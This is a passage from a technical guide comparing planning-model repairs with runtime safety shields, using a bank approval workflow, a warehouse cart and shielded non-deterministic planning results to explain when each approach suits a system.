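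Their proof shows that no sequence of permitted actions reaches a forbidden state, but not that a permitted action is always available. Suppose a designer splits the cart's track after cell 4. The shield for the first half would let the cart hold speed 3 at cell 4, since this takes it to cell 7, which isn't forbidden. The shield for the second half would then have no safe action to permit, because a cart at cell 7 and speed 3 can't stop in time. To prevent this, the designer can compute the shield for the second half first and treat every hopeless entry state as forbidden in the first half. If agents can also travel back, the designer has to repeat the calculation for both halves until neither changes.

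## Choosing between a repair and a runtime shield

In the harder version of the approval workflow, where no action deletes anything, every one-edit repair loses an outcome, and the two-edit repair makes each outcome erase the other. A runtime shield avoids both problems by blocking `approve` once staff have escalated a case and `escalate` once they have approved it.

The table covers every state that a case with client concerns can reach while the shield is active. `documents-submitted` and `client-concerns` are true in all of these states.

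| Other facts that are true | Actions that apply | Action the shield blocks |
|---|---|---|
| none | submit | none |
| `application-complete` | submit, approve, escalate | none |
| `application-complete`, `approved` | submit, approve, escalate | escalate |
| `application-complete`, `escalated` | submit, approve, escalate | approve |

The shield blocks two of the ten state-action pairs. Staff can still choose either outcome, and each action has the same effects as before. Submitting the documents again changes nothing, so an action is always available and the designer doesn't have to add a waiting action. By comparison, making `approve` require `safe-client` disables `approve` in all three states where it applies, though only one of those approvals leads straight to the forbidden state.

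### The shield's rule as preconditions

This rule can be written as two new preconditions: `approve` requires `escalated` to be false, and `escalate` requires `approved` to be false. Lin and colleagues' method can find this pair of edits, but Pozanco and colleagues' definition rules it out. If preconditions can only require facts to be true, they can't enforce the rule. Escalating a case only adds a fact, so any preconditions that were true before the escalation are still true after it. New preconditions therefore can't block `approve` after an escalation without also blocking it before.

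The modeller can avoid this problem by adding the opposite facts `not-escalated` and `not-approved`, which `escalate` and `approve` delete, respectively. These facts must be in the model before the repair search begins, because the three kinds of edit can't create them. If the modeller then allows only new preconditions and requires that "submit, approve" and "submit, escalate" still work, the only smallest repair makes `approve` require `not-escalated` and `escalate` require `not-approved`, which is the same rule the shield enforces.

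An existing fact can sometimes do this job. In the three-edit repair, `approve` and `escalate` both use up `application-complete`, but the bank then loses its record that the application was complete.

### Two meanings of "smallest"

Unlike a smallest repair, which has the shortest description, the best shield is the one that interferes least. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, call a shield minimally interfering if it disables an action exactly when allowing it would make safety impossible to guarantee. This definition puts no limit on the length of the shield's table.

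The two measures can differ greatly. If the bank can also send ten optional letters, each of the workflow's states splits into 1,024, one for every combination of letters sent. The shield then blocks 2,048 state-action pairs, but two preconditions still describe it. Removing `approved` from the effects of `approve` takes one edit and ends approval in all of those states.

A repair's preconditions apply everywhere, so they have to describe all the permitted states at once. Suppose the bank lets staff approve an escalated case after a specialist signs it off. Approval is allowed if the case is not escalated *or* has a signature. A list of preconditions can't contain "or", so a repair needs two versions of `approve`, while a shield needs only one.

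Rules about the past require memory in either approach. For example, a limit on a car's acceleration depends on three successive positions. Cano and colleagues prove that a shield for such a rule must remember the last two positions and can check the third as the car is about to move there. A planning model would need extra facts to record the remembered positions, and every movement action would need to update them.

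### Turning a computed shield into conditions on actions

Control engineers have methods that combine the two approaches. In *Nonblocking and Safe Control of Discrete-Event Systems Modeled as Extended Finite Automata* (2011), Ouedraogo, Kumar and colleagues compute a supervisor by tightening *guards*. A guard, much like a precondition, is a condition on variables that must hold before an event can happen. The algorithm keeps the original model's structure and tightens guards only on events the supervisor can prevent. The paper proves that the result permits as much safe behaviour as possible.

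In one of their examples, two events alternate and change a counter *x* that starts at 0. The first adds 2 and requires *x* < 8. The second adds 1 and requires *x* < 9, but a new rule permits it only when *x* < 7. Tightening the second event's guard isn't enough, because if the first event happens at *x* = 6, the counter rises to 8 and the system is stuck halfway through its cycle. The first event's guard must also change, from *x* < 8 to *x* < 5, which an engineer who edited only the event named in the rule would miss.

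Another option is to compute the supervisor first and simplify it afterwards. *Extraction and Representation of a Supervisor Using Guards in Extended Finite Automata* (2008) describes supervisors with so many states that they use a lot of memory and users can't read them. Its method extracts guards from the computed supervisor and attaches them to the original model.

Designers can also write the conditions themselves. *Pure-Past Action Masking*, by Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, gives each action a formula about the present and past, and the agent may take the action only when its formula is true. For the water tank described earlier, the agent may open the valve if the level is at most 93 litres and the valve, if closed, has been closed for three seconds. The paper proves that these masks can express any rule a shield can, and that the agent can still learn the best policy the masks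 allow.

Varricchione and colleagues' mask adds little computation, whereas computing a shield from a rule in temporal logic can take time doubly exponential in the rule's length. But with a mask, the designer has to work out the 93-litre limit, which Alshiekh and colleagues' program found by solving a game. The designer also has to check that the mask always leaves at least one action available, which Varricchione and colleagues assume.

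### Shielded planning with uncertain outcomes

A planner can also apply a shield while it searches for a way to reach an ordinary goal. *Shielded FOND* (Bonassi, De Giacomo and colleagues) studies this for actions with several possible outcomes. FOND stands for "fully observable non-deterministic", meaning the agent can see the current state but can't predict which outcome will follow. A solution is a strategy that specifies what to do after each outcome. It must reach the goal and obey the shield at every step.

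Their shields are formulas about the present and past, such as a rule that a cleaning robot mustn't leave a room until it has cleaned all of it. To avoid storing the whole history, the program adds facts that record what was true one step earlier and updates them after every action. To evaluate the formula "*a* has held since *b*", it checks only whether *b* is true now, or whether *a* is true now and the formula was true one step earlier.

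Bonassi and colleagues then turn the shielded task into an ordinary FOND task in three ways:

1. *Shield in the goal.* The goal also requires that the rule has never been broken. The actions don't change, so the planner may go on exploring long after a violation has made success impossible.
2. *Check the current state.* Every action requires the rule to hold now, and so does the goal. The planner can still consider an action that breaks the rule, but nothing can follow it.
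3. *Check the next state.* Every action requires the rule to hold after each of its possible outcomes, so the planner can't consider an action that might break it.

The third encoding uses *regression*, which translates a condition on the next state into a condition on the current one. A fact will be true after an action if the action adds it, or if it is already true and the action doesn't delete it. In the approval workflow, `approve` makes `approved` true and doesn't change `escalated`, so "not both approved and escalated" will hold after an approval exactly when `escalated` is false now. The same calculation for `escalate` requires `approved` to be false, so regression produces both of the shield's preconditions automatically.

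Bonassi and colleagues tested the encodings on 56 tasks, using one planner with a limit of 900 seconds and 8 GB of memory per task:

| Domain | Tasks | Solved with the shield in the goal | Solved by checking the current state | Solved by checking the next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning robot | 24 | 18 | 24 | 21 |
| Blocksworld | 16 | 2 | 12 | 13 |
| Coffee-delivery robot | 16 | 11 | 16 | 13 |
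| Total | 56 | 31 | 52 | 47 |

With the next-state check, the planner usually examined fewer states but took longer on each one. When the cleaning robot had to keep some charge in its battery, the planner on average expanded 560 states in 106 seconds with the next-state check and 746 states in 24 seconds with the current-state check. The next-state check added as many as 17,332 rules for computing derived facts, while the current-state check added an average of 41.

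Preconditions did worst in the earlier tests of avoid conditions, but those preconditions were full formulas. Each action in the current-state encoding requires a single derived fact, which the planner can handle much more easily.

Bonassi and colleagues point out that an agent that acts while still planning can't undo a violation, so it needs the next-state check rather than the fastest encoding. Even that check looks only one step ahead, so it would let the cart from the earlier example go too fast to stop in time. The planner would reject any strategy that did this, since the cart couldn't reach its goal, but a learning agent choosing freely among the permitted actions might do it. The guarantee therefore covers only the planner's strategies, and other agents need a shield computed from the winning region.

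### When someone else can act

Suppose the bank's fraud-detection system can escalate any completed application with client concerns, and the shield can't prevent the escalation. Blocking approval after an escalation is no longer enough, because the system might escalate a case that staff have already approved. The shield therefore has to block every approval of a client with concerns. For these clients, the result is the same as with the `safe-client` repair.

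A modeller who prefers a repair can model the automatic escalation as an ordinary action and leave it out of *M*. The proof of unsolvability then covers the escalation, because a plan that leads to failure can combine anyone's actions.

*Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020) deals with such events by choosing plans carefully instead of editing actions. In one example, an underwater vehicle collects samples in an area where passing ships can destroy it. A state is called safe if events alone can't make the goal unreachable. The vehicle replans only in safe states and travels between them on plans that work whatever the ships do. These plans usually have to be short, because the ships could be in more places as time passes.

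### The two approaches compared

| | Repair | Runtime shield |
|---|---|---|
| What someone must know | Every action's preconditions and effects, and the possible starting states | Which states can follow each action, and the state the system is in now |
| When the computation happens | Before use, and again after any change to the model or the rules | Usually before use, with a quick check at every action |
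| Who has to obey it | Everyone who uses an edited action | Only agents whose actions pass through the shield |
| What it guarantees | No sequence of modelled actions leads from the starting state to a forbidden state | An agent that starts in the winning region stays there; some probabilistic shields limit the overall risk instead |
| What people may lose | Whole outcomes, unless the search has to preserve them | Actions that are dangerous in the model but may be safe in reality |
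| How failure shows | The real system does something the edited model rules out, or nobody can reach a wanted outcome | No action passes, overrides become frequent, or the system enters a state the model can't explain |

The same shield can work with any agent because it doesn't depend on how the agent makes its decisions. Heck and colleagues define a shield as a function that takes the history and the agent's choice and returns the choice to carry out. A shield does need some model of which actions are unsafe and when. Alshiekh and colleagues call this requirement the main downside of their approach but argue that it is unavoidable when safety depends on the state of the environment.

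If that model proves wrong during operation, a program can try to repair the shield's specification. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mine pump that must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The original shield assumes that high water and methane never occur together, so its behaviour is undefined if they do.

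Their system watches for broken assumptions and pauses the agent when it finds one. It then weakens the assumption to fit what happened and checks whether a shield can still meet all the requirements. If not, it also weakens the requirements as little as possible and computes a new shield. It reports which rules it changed.

In the mine, no setting of the pump satisfies both rules when the water is high and methane is present, so at least one rule has to be weakened. The program can find a consistent set of rules, but it can't determine whether the mine's owners would rather risk a flood or an explosion. Engineers should settle such priorities in advance and mark any rule that the program must never weaken.

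### Making the restriction hold in the real system

An edited model protects the bank only if the bank's software enforces the edits. A new precondition has to become a check inside the function that approves cases. Hiding the approval button on one screen isn't enough if staff can approve cases from another screen, or if an overnight program approves them in bulk.

The check and the action also have to happen as one step. In a planning model, only one action happens at a time, but two employees may open the same case at once. If one approves it while the other escalates it, both checks can pass before either result is saved, and the case ends up in the forbidden state. Locking the case from the check until the result is saved prevents this. A runtime shield that handles several requests at once needs the same protection.

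A runtime shield works only if every action passes through it. If the bank puts a shield in front of an automated agent, employees can still approve escalated cases, and so can the agent if it has another way into the database. The shield also needs up-to-date information, because it may allow an approval if its data doesn't yet show the escalation.

Designers have to decide what happens when the shield crashes or responds too late. The bank's software can block all approvals until the shield is working again, which causes some delay. Doing nothing isn't always safe for a moving robot, because it may keep rolling towards an obstacle. It needs a backup, such as a brake that engages when the shield stops sending signals.

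### How to choose

1. List everyone and everything that can change the state, and mark the changes that nobody can prevent. If those changes alone can lead to a forbidden state, neither method can keep the system safe until someone changes the environment or the starting state.
2. Find out whether anyone can change the real actions. If the software comes from a supplier who won't alter it, or the danger comes from the laws of motion, use a runtime shield.
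3. If the actions can change, work out the most permissive safe rule and try to write it as a condition on each action. If the conditions are short and use information that the system already records, build them into the actions. Otherwise, a shield that looks up the answer is easier to maintain.
4. If outcomes are uncertain and a ban on all risk would leave nothing useful to do, use a probabilistic shield. Pozanco and colleagues' repairs have no way to represent an acceptable risk.
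5. For a shield, trace every route by which an action can reach the real system. Close any route that avoids the shield, or put the check further along, where the routes meet.
6. Before launch, try the old route to failure on the real system. If there is a shield, switch it off during a test and make sure that the system stops safely.

The approval workflow suits a repair, provided that the bank controls its own software and can prevent every escalation. The rule takes two short checks, the outcomes of the actions are certain, and many employees and programs use the same actions. Building the checks into `approve` and `escalate` protects all of them. The modeller should still run a planner on the edited model to confirm that both outcomes are reachable and the forbidden state isn't, and the bank should check any half-finished cases it imports.

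A runtime shield is a better fit for a warehouse cart that learns its own routes and whose brakes occasionally fail. A repair can't remove the cart's momentum, and whether the cart should be allowed to accelerate depends on its position, its speed and the chance that its brakes will fail. The shield should sit just before the motor controller, so that it also checks commands from a person with a remote control.
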